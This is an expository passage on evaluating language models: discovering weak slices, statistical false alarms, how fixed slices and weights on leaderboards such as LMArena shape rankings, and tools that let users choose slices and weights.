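A coherent slice can mislead because software that searches for errors may leave out similar prompts that the model got right. Suppose a test set has 200 prompts about converting units, and the model gets 140 of them right. Its accuracy on them is 70%, the same as on the whole test. A program that favours high error rates might return 40 of these prompts, including 36 of the 60 failures. All 40 are about unit conversion and the model got only 10% of them right, so a reader would naturally conclude that it is bad at converting units, even though it does as well on the full 200 as on the test overall.

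The 36 failures might still share something narrower, such as temperatures below zero, in which case the slice is real but the description is too broad. They might also share nothing except having gone wrong. The evaluator can find out by collecting every prompt that fits the description, including those the program left out, and scoring the model on all of them. Johnson and colleagues approximated this with their samples of photographs.

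How much a method risks this problem depends on when it takes the errors into account:

| Method | What it groups | How errors or performance affect the groups |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | Questions, by skill | Not at all until the tree is complete |
| Skill-slices | Questions, by skill used in the solution | Not at all |
| Domino | Images | Errors help determine the groups |
| BehaviorBox | Words in context | The two models' probabilities help determine the groups |
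| ErrorMap | Wrong answers | The groups contain nothing else |
| ProbeLLM | Failures on new questions | The groups contain only failures, but nearby successes help describe them |

EvalTree's nodes include the questions that the model got right, so this kind of selection does not affect their scores. A node's description can still be broader than the questions in it. Zeng and colleagues' test on new questions addressed this too, because it scored the models on every question that matched the description.

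### False alarms from testing many slices

Testing many discovered slices produces false alarms, just as testing many fixed slices does. Suppose a tree has 100 nodes and the model's true accuracy is exactly at the threshold on every one. At the 5% level, about five of them will be flagged as weak by chance. If ten other nodes are truly weak and the test catches them all, about a third of the flagged nodes will be false alarms.

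False alarms will also have convincingly low scores. In the earlier example with 40 questions and a threshold of 70%, EvalTree flags a node only if the model gets 22 or fewer right, so any node with a true accuracy of 70% that it flags by mistake will show an accuracy of 55% or less.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of tests, and suggest that users account for it when choosing the threshold. For a node with 50 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, tightening the threshold from 70% to 60% cuts the chance of a false alarm from around 5% to well under 0.1%. But the test will then miss most nodes of that size with a true accuracy of 55%. Requiring a node's larger children to be weak as well removes some false alarms, but not those in small nodes at the bottom of the tree.

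The usual statistical remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the nodes by p-value, the probability that a sound node would look at least that weak by chance. With 100 nodes, to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged nodes to about 10%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, and so on up to 0.1. It then flags every node up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit.

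Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called Janus that estimates how much error rates can differ by chance. The evaluator first lists yes-or-no properties of the prompts, such as whether a prompt is long. Janus measures how much the error rate differs between prompts with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the prompts and measures the difference again. The shuffled properties, called decoys, have no real connection to the errors, so any difference measured with them is due to chance.

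At any proposed cut-off, Janus estimates the share of false findings as

(number of properties × share of decoys above the cut-off) / number of properties above the cut-off.

Suppose that 8 of 40 properties and 4 of 200 decoys show a difference of at least 20 points. Luck would then account for about 40 × 4/200 = 0.8 properties, or 10% of the 8. Properties that pass get a second check on prompts that Janus has not yet used, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

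Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5. In an artificial task of looking up codes in linked tables, the model made errors on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Janus confirmed this difference and five related or smaller ones. On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine, an existing program, found groups with high error rates, but Janus confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen to test.

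The groups may still be real. The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, and half of them were kept for the second check. In simulations of audits that size, Janus confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. To succeed in 80% of simulations, it needed a difference of about 36 points in the larger sample or 46 in the smaller one. Even a single ordinary test at the 5% level needs about 170 prompts on each side to detect a 15-point difference 80% of the time, so an evaluator with a hundred or so prompts can find only very large weaknesses.

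The second check prevented more false findings than the decoys did. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that any finding would be false, Janus reported at least one confirmed pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. Without that check, both methods gave false findings about three times as often. An evaluator could therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard procedure, and focus on holding back some prompts for a second check.

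### Asking a person about a few examples

People can also help during the search instead of interpreting its results at the end. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 wrongly said that Montreal is further north than London and that somebody moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person who sees both errors may suspect that the model treats colder places as more northern, and can check whether further errors fit the pattern.

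In active slice discovery, software chooses which examples a person labels as inside or outside the slice. It trains a small classifier on the few examples already labelled, has the person label those the classifier is least certain about, then retrains it and repeats. This needs fewer labels because examples that the classifier already places with high confidence would improve it little.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. The classifier's input was Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of the comments. For a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. Labeling the examples the classifier was most uncertain about worked better than choosing examples at random or for variety.

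A few hundred labels were enough to identify comments about women or Christians, which often share obvious words. But in one set of comparisons, results improved little for some slices based on reactions, including "disagree" and "sad", with fewer than 1,000 labels. The 85.8% result came from a different classifier that needed careful tuning. It is probably somewhat optimistic because it was the highest test accuracy among the setups tried. As with LMArena's creative writing labels, accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many comments belong to the slice.

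The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of discovery, because people had defined the slices beforehand and the existing labels stood in for a person's answers. The results show that software can learn the boundaries of some slices from a few hundred answers, but not that a person who starts with two puzzling errors about latitude will recognise the right pattern, or answer consistently while still working out what the pattern is.

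## What do fixed slices and weights assume about users?

Slice discovery can reveal that a model is weak at trigonometry, but not how much trigonometry should count. Somebody has to decide that, and on most leaderboards it isn't the person who will use the model. Jung and colleagues see this as a basic fault of leaderboards. Their criticism amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. A model's rank depends on which slices the evaluator uses and how much weight each one gets.
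2. Choosing slices and weights means taking a view of which uses of a model matter most.
3. People who read the ranking use models for different things, so their priorities differ.
4. An evaluator who fixes the slices and weights therefore settles the priorities of every reader, including those who would have chosen differently.

The criticism covers disaggregated results as well as single averages. An evaluator who publishes 20 slice scores has still chosen the 20 slices.

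A ranking with no measurement error can still be wrong for a particular reader. But the argument also relies on two assumptions that the list leaves out. It assumes that different priorities lead to different choices of model, which is false if one model is best at everything. It also assumes that the ranking exists to help each reader choose, though a regulator or a researcher tracking progress may want it for something else.

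### How weights and boundaries pick the winner

Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 70 and 72. If coding has weight w and writing has weight 1 − w, the aggregate scores are

A = 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w

B = 70w + 72(1 − w) = 72 − 2w.

A leads only if 22w is greater than 12, so coding must carry more than about 55% of the weight. Nothing in the scores justifies setting the weight above or below that point. The loss from a bad choice depends on the reader. Someone who splits their time equally between coding and writing loses one point by picking A, and someone who only writes loses 12.

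The boundaries between slices matter too. With equal weights, B wins by 71 to 70. Now suppose the evaluator splits coding into front-end and back-end programming, and each model scores the same on both parts as it did on coding overall. With three equally weighted slices, A wins by 73.3 to 70.7. The models and their answers are unchanged, but coding now carries two-thirds of the weight. Splitting writing instead has the opposite effect:

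| Equally weighted slices | Weight on coding | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, writing | 50% | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Front-end, back-end, writing | 67% | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Coding, business writing, fiction | 33% | 66.7 | 71.3 |

An evaluator could prevent this by keeping the total weight on coding at one half, but the slice boundaries would still limit the priorities a reader can express. Suppose A's 60 on writing is the average of 78 on business letters and 42 on fiction, while B scores 72 on both. A reader who does equal amounts of coding and letter-writing should choose A, which averages 79 on those tasks to B's 71. If the evaluator publishes only the combined writing score, the same reader will calculate 70 for A and 71 for B, and choose B.

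Once the slice scores are public, readers can apply their own weights, but they need the prompts and the graded answers to change the slice boundaries. The criticism of fixed slices and weights therefore applies fully to a leaderboard that publishes only one number. If an evaluator publishes every slice score, the criticism applies mainly to the boundaries.

### Earlier forms of the criticism

Researchers made parts of this argument before chatbot leaderboards existed. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) points out that a plain average over tasks implicitly weights groups of tasks. Of its 19 image tasks, 7 use ordinary photographs, 4 use specialist images such as medical scans, and 8 test understanding of a scene's structure, so a plain average gives these groups 37%, 21% and 42% of the weight. The researchers compared this with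 alternatives, including equal weight for each group, but kept the plain average because it was easy to interpret.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of tasks can affect model rankings. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and ranked the models by their average on every possible set of four tasks. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first at least once, and almost 60 of the 70 top-three lists disagreed with one another. This is a severe test, because leaving out four tasks cuts their weight to zero. Many of the models were also variations on one design, so near-ties probably explain some of the changes in ranking.

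Dehghani and colleagues conclude that every benchmark reflects a view of what is important. They add that averaging favours all-rounders over models that do one thing very well, although a practitioner may need a specialist.

The closest earlier work is *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020), which borrows from economics the idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. The paper treats a leaderboard as a consumer that benefits only from a model's rank, and compares it with people who build software with language models. Those people benefit from any gain in accuracy, even one that leaves the rank unchanged. They also have to deal with the model's size, speed and energy use, which don't affect its rank.

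Suppose an older program scores 81% on a task, the leading model scores 92%, and a small, cheap model scores 85%. The small model might suit many people best, but it would never top the leaderboard, so the leaderboard gives developers little incentive to build it. A model can also rank first and be useless to someone who can't afford to run it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no ranking can satisfy all practitioners, because they value different things. They want leaderboards to require figures on cost and speed, and to report performance for the worst-served group. They also suggest letting each user weight each measure, an idea that Jung and colleagues' interface extends to kinds of prompt. This extension adds a difficulty, because users may not agree on which prompts count as "writing", whereas they can agree on how to measure a model's response time and disagree only about how much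 it matters.

Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, weighted individual test items instead of measures. Weighting the items by difficulty changed the ranking of ten models. They also built a prototype leaderboard that users could adapt to their own area.

### Weights that nobody chose

On LMArena, the default weights depend on who visits the site. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in their data concern programming and related topics. They attribute this to an overrepresentation of software developers and AI practitioners, whose needs may differ from other people's. The data also include the thousand or more prompts that are only greetings and the 205 versions of the question about the letter "r" in "strawberry".

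These oddities differ greatly in importance. A thousand greetings are about 0.7% of the votes, so a 20-point advantage in win rate on greetings adds only 0.15 points to a model's overall lead. The strawberry question has about a fifth of that weight, so it can distort the ranking for a narrow topic, but hardly the overall one. Programming has a much larger effect. A model that wins 60% of its votes on programming and 50% on everything else has an overall win rate of 53% when programming makes up 30% of the votes, and 51% when it makes up 10%. A difference of two points is enough to reorder closely matched models.

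The official ranking also doesn't count every greeting. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) report in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that the site kept at most 25 occurrences of each of the thousand or so most common prompts. These were mostly greetings in various languages, and the limit removed about 8.6% of all votes. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that 2.1% of prompts were some form of "hi" in a later sample of 355,575 votes from May to December 2024, and stated that the site removes the excess before calculating the final rankings. Counts from the released data can therefore overstate the influence of greetings on the official ranking.

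The rule is sensible, since most answers to "hello" reveal little about a model. It is also a decision about weights, and in 2024 it affected far more votes than the greetings in Jung and colleagues' data. So LMArena's weights depend partly on the traffic it happens to get and partly on its staff's judgment about which traffic should count.

Weighting by traffic is appropriate for predicting which model a typical LMArena visitor would prefer on a typical visit. Few readers need that prediction, because hospitals, schools and people who never visit chatbot comparison sites have their own mixes of prompts.

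### Do people differ enough for this to matter?

Users can differ in the tasks they want done, as a programmer and a novelist do, or in how they judge the same answers. Weighting the kinds of prompt helps account for differences in task, but differences in taste call for separate results for different groups of people. The argument holds if either difference is common.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well an overall model ranking reflects individual users' tastes. They took LMArena data from 2023 and selected the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times, then ranked the models for each user using only that user's votes. The average rank correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry strengths and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust each model's score after every vote. The researchers conclude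 that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

Noise could explain most of this. The users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models, so each model took part in about six of a typical user's votes. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 points. If the models' true win rates typically lie 12 points from the average, a user who agreed perfectly with everyone else would still produce a ranking with a correlation of only about 0.5 with the overall one. Gârbacea and colleagues report confidence intervals for the average correlation, but these don't address this problem. A better check would repeatedly draw 59 random votes from the whole pool and measure how well the resulting rankings match the overall one.

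The gap between the two methods also suggests noise, since both use the same votes from the same people and differences in taste can't explain it. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that Bradley–Terry gives extreme strengths to models with very few votes. For example, a model that has won its only comparison has no finite best estimate of its strength.

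Evidence from larger groups is more reliable but mixed. Petrova and colleagues found age differences, which suggest that tastes vary. But *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers creative work for marketing, reported broadly consistent ratings of models across age groups from 25 to 64. Larger shifts appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations each.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found even closer agreement when people judged how persuasive models were. Political, age and gender groups all produced nearly the same ranking as the full sample. Agreement with the overall ranking was 0.98 for the 774 people aged 18 to 30. It was 0.78 for those aged 70 or over, but that group had only 58 people.

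Such agreement barely weakens Jung and colleagues' argument, because each of these studies covers a single kind of task. A programmer and a novelist may agree on which model codes best and which writes the best stories, but still need different models.

Topic slices also don't capture differences in how people approach the same task. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote benchmark prompts to suit four imagined users, such as a beginner, and judged the answers by what each user would value. It used neutral rewordings as a control. GPT-5.1 did relatively badly for beginner and intermediate users on the original prompts, but its win rate rose sharply on the rewritten ones. This suggests that results from a "coding" slice written in one style can mislead people who ask in another, although imagined users are weaker evidence than real ones.

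### Can a formula set the weights?

If nobody can justify a set of weights, a rule might produce one. Several researchers have tried to build such rules, mainly to stop repeated tasks from distorting an average. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, observe that benchmark designers typically choose weights arbitrarily, and that adding many similar tasks unfairly favours models that do well on them. The evaluator caused the same problem by splitting coding in two.

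Switching from averages to votes doesn't help by itself. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight alternatives to the average, based on the models' rankings on each task. If each task has one vote, A and B tie with one vote each across coding and writing, but after the split A wins two to one.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, a weighting rule that ignores exact copies. It is based on a game in which one player picks models to get a high score and the other picks tasks to keep the score low. Each task's weight is the probability that the second player picks it when neither player can gain by changing strategy. If a task appears twice, the copies share its probability. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the rule to Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs of the time.

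The method naturally produces ties. In the example, the player who picks tasks would choose coding 54.5% of the time, the weight at which A and B both score 70.9. A tie is reasonable if the reader's priorities are completely unknown, but it doesn't help a reader who knows what they want. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also objects that Nash averaging can end up judging models on only a few tasks when far more data are available, and that a method that ignores copies prevents the evaluator from giving an important task more weight.

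Exact copies are rare in practice, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed a rule for near-copies:

1. Place each task at a point in space, with similar tasks close together.
2. Draw a ball of the same radius around every task.
3. Let each location inside the balls cast one vote, shared equally among the tasks whose balls contain it.
4. Set each task's weight to its share of all the votes.

Similar tasks have overlapping balls, so they get less combined weight than distant tasks would. The evaluator still has to choose the distances and the radius, and these choices can change which model wins. Suppose the tasks lie on a line, the radius is 1, and writing is far from both kinds of coding. If the two coding slices are 0.3 apart, together they get 53.5% of the weight and B wins. If they are 0.5 apart, they get 55.6% and A wins. The rule replaces an arbitrary choice of weights with a choice of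 distances, which is easier to discuss openly but still has to be justified.

Reducing the weight of repeated tasks also assumes that the repeats add no information. But if a third of a company's staff ask for help with spreadsheets, the repetition shows what they need.

### One ranking for several groups

Haghtalab and colleagues instead keep a single ranking, but try to ensure that every large group of users finds something it likes near the top. In their example, 60% of users prefer six models, a to f, in alphabetical order, and 40% prefer them in reverse. Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f, so its top three are the minority's three least favourite.

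The votes between each pair of models aren't enough to detect this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population in which the votes between every pair split as they do in the first, but every user's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three suit everybody. Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking in both cases because it doesn't account for which votes came from the same person.

The proposed remedy is a condition called local stability. For any number k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three models, a, b and c. The limit for k = 3 is one-third, so the ranking fails.

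To test real rankings, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users based on 20 LMArena models and the site's 20 largest prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five models when users within a category mostly agreed. The researchers' own rankings met the condition throughout.

This weakens the claim that a fixed ranking must ignore people with unusual priorities. But a group with less than 1/k of users has no guarantee for the top k models, and the size of each group in the simulation depends on LMArena's traffic. The condition also doesn't restrict which model ranks first, because when k is 1 the limit is 100% of users and any model satisfies it. Readers therefore benefit only if they try several of the top models. The method also has to choose each user's comparisons based on earlier votes, so evaluators can't simply apply it to existing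 data.

### What slice discovery and prompt-specific rankings leave to choose

Slice discovery doesn't require naming the slices beforehand, but someone still has to choose how to measure similarity, how many groups to form and which score to use. Jung and colleagues made all of these choices for their own topics. Arena's analysis counted two prompts as duplicates when their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.7, a threshold its staff set by reading examples. EvalTree's users choose the accuracy below which a skill counts as weak. None of these methods produces weights, because how often a model fails on a group of prompts doesn't determine how much that group matters.

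Prompt-to-Leaderboard goes further by predicting a ranking from the text of a prompt. Jung and colleagues object that it still depends on predetermined ideas of what makes a good evaluation. That seems right about the score, because the predictions reflect what LMArena's voters prefer. But the objection seems too harsh about the weights, since a company that supplies its own logged prompts gets a ranking weighted by its own use.

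The choice of score can matter more than the choice of people. In the study of persuasion, reweighting the demographic groups would barely have changed the overall ranking, because each group's ranking was close to it. But every group's ranking differed substantially from one based on formal measures of argument, and for people aged 18 to 30 the agreement was only 0.37.

### Comparison over time

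Defenders of fixed schemes can reply that people can track progress only if the measure stays the same. Suppose a new version of model A improves from 80 to 82 on coding and from 60 to 62 on writing. With equal weights, its aggregate rises from 70 to 72. If the weight on coding also rises to 70%, the new aggregate is 76, and four of the six points gained come from the change in weights.

Comparing models over time is a good reason to keep weights constant, but not a reason for everyone to use the same ones. A company that always gives coding 70% of the weight can compare models from year to year just as well. A shared scheme also lets different people discuss the same number, which is useful to researchers and journalists.

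LMArena's overall ranking only partly has this advantage, because its weights change as its visitors do. Arena found that people often test new models with familiar puzzles. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of fresh prompts fell sharply and versions of the strawberry question were among the most common. Arena also changes its methods, but according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has logged those changes publicly since July 2025 and publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can at least see when the methods changed.

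Fixed slices and weights also give developers a target to optimize for. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tasks as voters and training a model on a benchmark's own datasets as vote manipulation. Letting readers choose their own weights would not stop such training if the prompts stayed the same. Fresh prompts would help more, and Arena reports that about three-quarters of its daily prompts are unlike any from earlier days.

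### Selective reporting

If everyone may choose their own slices, developers can choose the ones that make their models look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) invents a worthless method that could truthfully be reported to beat the standard method on all 20 datasets shown, because those 20 were selected from a larger collection. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), one algorithm was better than another on average across 66 datasets, but a selective reporter could make it look worse. Similarly, six models each came first on at least one of the 70 sets of SuperGLUE tasks, and the developer of any of them could publish a set on which it came first.

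This is a strong argument against letting the seller choose the weights. It is a weaker argument against letting the buyer choose them, because a buyer gains nothing from being misled. Buyers can still fool themselves, for instance by adjusting the weights until their favourite model wins. They can prevent this by writing the weights down before looking at the results, much like stating a hypothesis before a confirmatory evaluation. This works equally well for weights that one team has chosen for itself.

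A shared scheme doesn't stop selective reporting either. LMArena combined everyone's votes into one ranking under the same rules, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't like. One company had tested 27 versions. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points above its true value by luck alone.

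### Groups that few users would weight

Fixed weights can also protect small groups. Suppose 1% of a leaderboard's readers speak Telugu, and each reader counts only scores in their own language. A developer could then neglect Telugu without its model dropping in 99% of the readers' rankings. If the evaluator instead gives 20 languages equal weight, Telugu makes up 5% of the score that every reader sees.

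Equal weighting protects Telugu speakers here. Fixed weights based on traffic would give their language 1%, so even a steep drop in accuracy would hardly change the aggregate. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose reporting the worst-served group, which would show the full drop. An evaluator could require that report and still let readers choose their own weights for everything else.

The reply does expose a gap in the argument, which holds only if the reader's priorities are the ones that should count. The people who choose a model are often not the people affected by its answers. Jung and colleagues want to give control to those who build applications, so in a hospital a software manager might set the weights for a model whose answers affect patients. A manager who gives no weight to a language that few patients speak has expressed a priority, but that doesn't mean the hospital should accept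 it. A regulator or professional body may have good reason to set a minimum standard for every slice that applies whatever weights are chosen.

### A model that leads in every slice

Weights don't matter at all if one model is best at everything. The difference between two models' aggregate scores is

w1·(a1 − b1) + w2·(a2 − b2) + ... + wK·(aK − bK),

where a and b are their scores on each slice. If every difference in brackets is positive, the sum is positive for any set of weights. A reader who knows this can ignore the question of priorities, provided both models' scores use the same weights.

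The result holds only for the slices the evaluator has chosen. A model can lead in writing on average and still trail in fiction, so a model that leads every slice may no longer do so when the slices are divided more finely. Leading every slice also seems uncommon among individual models. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader in Haghtalab and colleagues' analysis, came first in only half of the 20 categories. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites earlier work showing a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. Tasks that rank the models differently provide more information, but they also make the overall ranking depend more on the weights.

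The same reasoning is more often useful for eliminating models than for choosing a winner. Suppose a third model, C, scores 65 on coding and 58 on writing. It trails both A and B on both slices, so no weighting of these scores would rank it first. A reader choosing between A and B only needs to know whether coding makes up more than 55% of their work, and most people can answer that without settling on exact weights. With real data, the margins of error have to be small enough to show that C is behind, and a reader might still want C if it is much cheaper.

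## What happens when users choose the slices and weights?

A leaderboard can leave some of these choices to its readers. The simplest way is to let them filter the results by category. More flexible tools let them set the weights or define the slices.

### Category filters and published weights

LMArena now offers many filters. After analysing more than 4 million image prompts, Arena concluded that a single ranking of image models was no longer sufficient, and added rankings by category. In May 2026 it added seven categories of web development, such as games, simulations and data applications. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September it introduced a redesigned overview page that shows how models perform across categories. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, reports that in November Arena added six narrower indexes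 for AI agents, including coding and tool use, and a ranking for 3D games and apps.

Arena's staff still define the categories. For web development, Arena clustered more than 250,000 prompts, then refined the groups to make them understandable, distinct and large enough to rank models reliably. A reader who picks a category sees a ranking computed in the usual way from that category's votes alone, which gives the category a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Someone who spends 60% of their time on dashboards and 40% on marketing sites has to combine two tables by hand, and some prompts may count in both because the categories overlap.

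For many readers, filtering a leaderboard by category changes the ranking little. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* compared the rankings in LMArena's text categories and found them fairly similar overall. The rankings for coding, mathematics and hard prompts were more similar to one another than to the ranking for creative writing.

An evaluator can also fix the weights but publish them. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weight of each test, and knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up 25% of the index. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model scores, uses these weights to calculate separate category scores, such as a coding score that is 60% one test and 40% another. Anyone with the nine test scores can apply different weights.

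### Adjustable weights on metrics

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a leaderboard that let readers adjust the weights on accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to small changes in wording. The site re-ranked the models immediately after each change. It covered four language tasks, including judging whether a review is positive.

Accuracy and gigabytes of memory need a common unit before anyone can average them. Dynaboard estimates an exchange rate from the models themselves:

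1. Sort the models by accuracy.
2. For each pair of neighbours in the list, divide the difference in memory by the difference in accuracy.
3. Average the results to get a rate in gigabytes per point of accuracy.

For the seven models on the review task, the rate is about 2.4 gigabytes per point, so saving one gigabyte counts as much as gaining about 0.4 points of accuracy. Over 60% of that average comes from one pair, RoBERTa and T5, which were only half a point apart in accuracy but 4.9 gigabytes apart in memory. This near-tie therefore largely determines how much memory counts for every model. Ma and colleagues intend the rates only as a starting point, which readers can correct by changing the weights.

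By default, accuracy has half the weight and the other four metrics share the rest. On the review task, this puts T5 third and FastText, a much faster and smaller model, last. When the researchers divided the weight among accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose to third, above T5, even though it was only 53% accurate and T5 was 73% accurate. That order could be right for someone who needs to run a model on a cheap device.

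The default weights can also give odd results. FastText ranks below a baseline that gives every review the same answer and is only 36% accurate. The baseline gets perfect scores for fairness and robustness because its answer never changes.

Dynaboard's readers could also weight the test datasets within each task, which is close to weighting slices. But the people in charge of each task chose the datasets, so readers could not define their own slices.

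### User-defined slices

Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) built *Zeno*, a tool that lets users define their own slices. They first interviewed 18 people who develop machine learning systems. All 18 tried to raise aggregate scores, but they also checked their models on real use cases because a good aggregate score had not guaranteed good performance after release. One said that managers often based decisions on a single score, even though different clients needed different trade-offs.

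A Zeno user can filter the test data by any recorded property and save the result as a slice. If a property is missing from the data, such as the loudness of each recording, a programmer can write a short function to compute it. Users can then set a test for the slice, such as accuracy above 70%, and Zeno highlights every version of the model that fails it. A test like this sets a minimum instead of a weight, so a high score on another slice cannot make up for a failure.

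Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno with four people in one-hour sessions. One participant was examining a program that detects breast cancer in X-ray images with 80% accuracy. After adding dozens of computed image properties, the participant found that the program did worse on dense tissue, which earlier scripts had not revealed. The result is plausible because human radiologists also find dense tissue difficult, but a search through dozens of properties will produce some false alarms. Another participant, who did not program, searched 2 million prompts and images from the image generator Stable Diffusion and saw only men in the images for prompts containing "scientist".

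None of the four cases involved a chatbot, and nobody used Zeno for long. The sessions show that people can quickly find suspicious slices with Zeno, but not whether they then build better systems.

### Choosing and weighting topics on LMArena

Jung and colleagues let users choose and weight slices for many models at once. The left side of their interface shows the topic tree the team built from LMArena's prompts. Users can add topics, remove subtopics, change the weights, and click a magnifying glass to read sample prompts. The right side ranks the models and shows each one's win rate in every selected topic as a coloured cell. Hovering over a cell shows the margin of error, and clicking it shows the prompts that the win rate is based on.

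The interface ranks models only by win rate, which depends partly on a model's opponents. For that reason, LMArena's *Arena Explorer*, an earlier tool for browsing topics, does not compare win rates across models. Jung and colleagues suggest that later versions let users pick a different metric for each topic, such as correctness for mathematics.

The data also cover only models that were on LMArena. To illustrate the interface, Jung and colleagues imagine a team choosing among about ten in-house models for teenage students. A real team would first have to collect votes or grades for those models.

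### What ten practitioners did with it

Jung and colleagues recruited ten people through a mailing list. All had developed or evaluated AI models, and they averaged 5.5 years of work experience. They included several AI engineers, a credit data analyst, a security consultant and a university lecturer. Each joined a 45-minute video call with an opening interview, a short tutorial, time to use the interface and a closing interview.

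Participants had to pick the most suitable of ten models for a particular job. Some used a job from their own work, while others got one from the researchers, such as a customer service chatbot for an online shop. They thought aloud as they worked and justified their final choice.

Much of the participants' work was choosing slices. One participant found that topics that looked relevant contained irrelevant subtopics. Another, who wanted a model for teaching mathematics, kept the high school and early undergraduate subtopics and left out the advanced ones. Participants also read sample prompts to check that a topic matched its name and to understand why a model had won.

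Some participants paid attention to sample size. One saw that a Kimi model had a 100% win rate in a mathematics education topic but dismissed the figure because it came from so few votes. This was sensible, because if a model wins five votes out of five, the 95% Wilson interval for its true win rate runs from 57% to 100%. Another participant added related topics to get more votes, which is a manual form of smoothing. Combining topics makes the estimate more precise but less specific to the user's needs.

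Two participants doubled the weight of topics that mattered more to them. Another saw that a MiniMax model did badly at comparing decimal numbers, but mentally gave that little weight because students could probably manage it themselves. That may have been a teacher's good judgement, but people also excuse the faults of a model they already like this way, and there was no way to tell from the session which had happened.

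The study shows that experienced people can learn the interface quickly and use it to ask reasonable questions, but not that it helps them choose better models. There was no comparison group, so the same people might have made the same choices with LMArena's ordinary category filters. The study also didn't measure how well the chosen models did the job. One participant reported choosing with more confidence after reading examples, but greater confidence doesn't mean the choice was better. A better test would randomly assign practitioners to this interface or an ordinary leaderboard, then have their customers rate the chosen models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

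### Taking weights from usage logs

The participants set their priorities by judgement. A company that already runs a chatbot could count what its users ask for instead:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the logs.
2. Sort them into the same slices as the evaluation data, using the same labelling method.
3. Use each slice's share of the sample as its weight.

The slices must not overlap, a condition that Jung and colleagues' topics meet and LMArena's own categories do not.

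The sample does not have to be large. With 1,000 prompts, a slice that makes up 30% of use gets a weight between about 27% and 33%. If the model scores 20 points lower on this slice than on everything else, a weight error of 3 percentage points changes the aggregate score by only about 0.6 points.

Labelling mistakes can matter more. LMArena's 2024 labeller for creative writing would have labelled 11% of the test prompts as creative writing, when about 7.6% were. The company can correct the measured share by multiplying it by the labeller's precision and dividing by its recall. It has to measure both on its own prompts, because precision falls when a slice is rarer.

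Some prompts will fit none of the slices. If these make up 15% of the log, the evaluation doesn't cover 15% of the company's use, and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 would hide that.

The company also has to decide whether to weight by prompt or by user. The two will give very different results if one enthusiast sends half the prompts. Logs also record only what people ask the current chatbot. If it is bad at Spanish, Spanish speakers may have stopped using it, which would make the weight on Spanish too low.

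Usage changes over time, so weights should be reported with the date of the usage they reflect. Arena found that business and consumer applications were becoming a larger share of its web development prompts, while the share of games and simulations was shrinking. In its text data, the share of hard prompts rises during the school year.

The evaluator's decisions can also change the mix of prompts. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into comparisons between two models. The prompts in these sessions are longer, harder and more often about coding, so counting the votes shifted the implicit weights in the overall ranking. A company that sets its own weights avoids this problem, though the prompts within each slice can still change.

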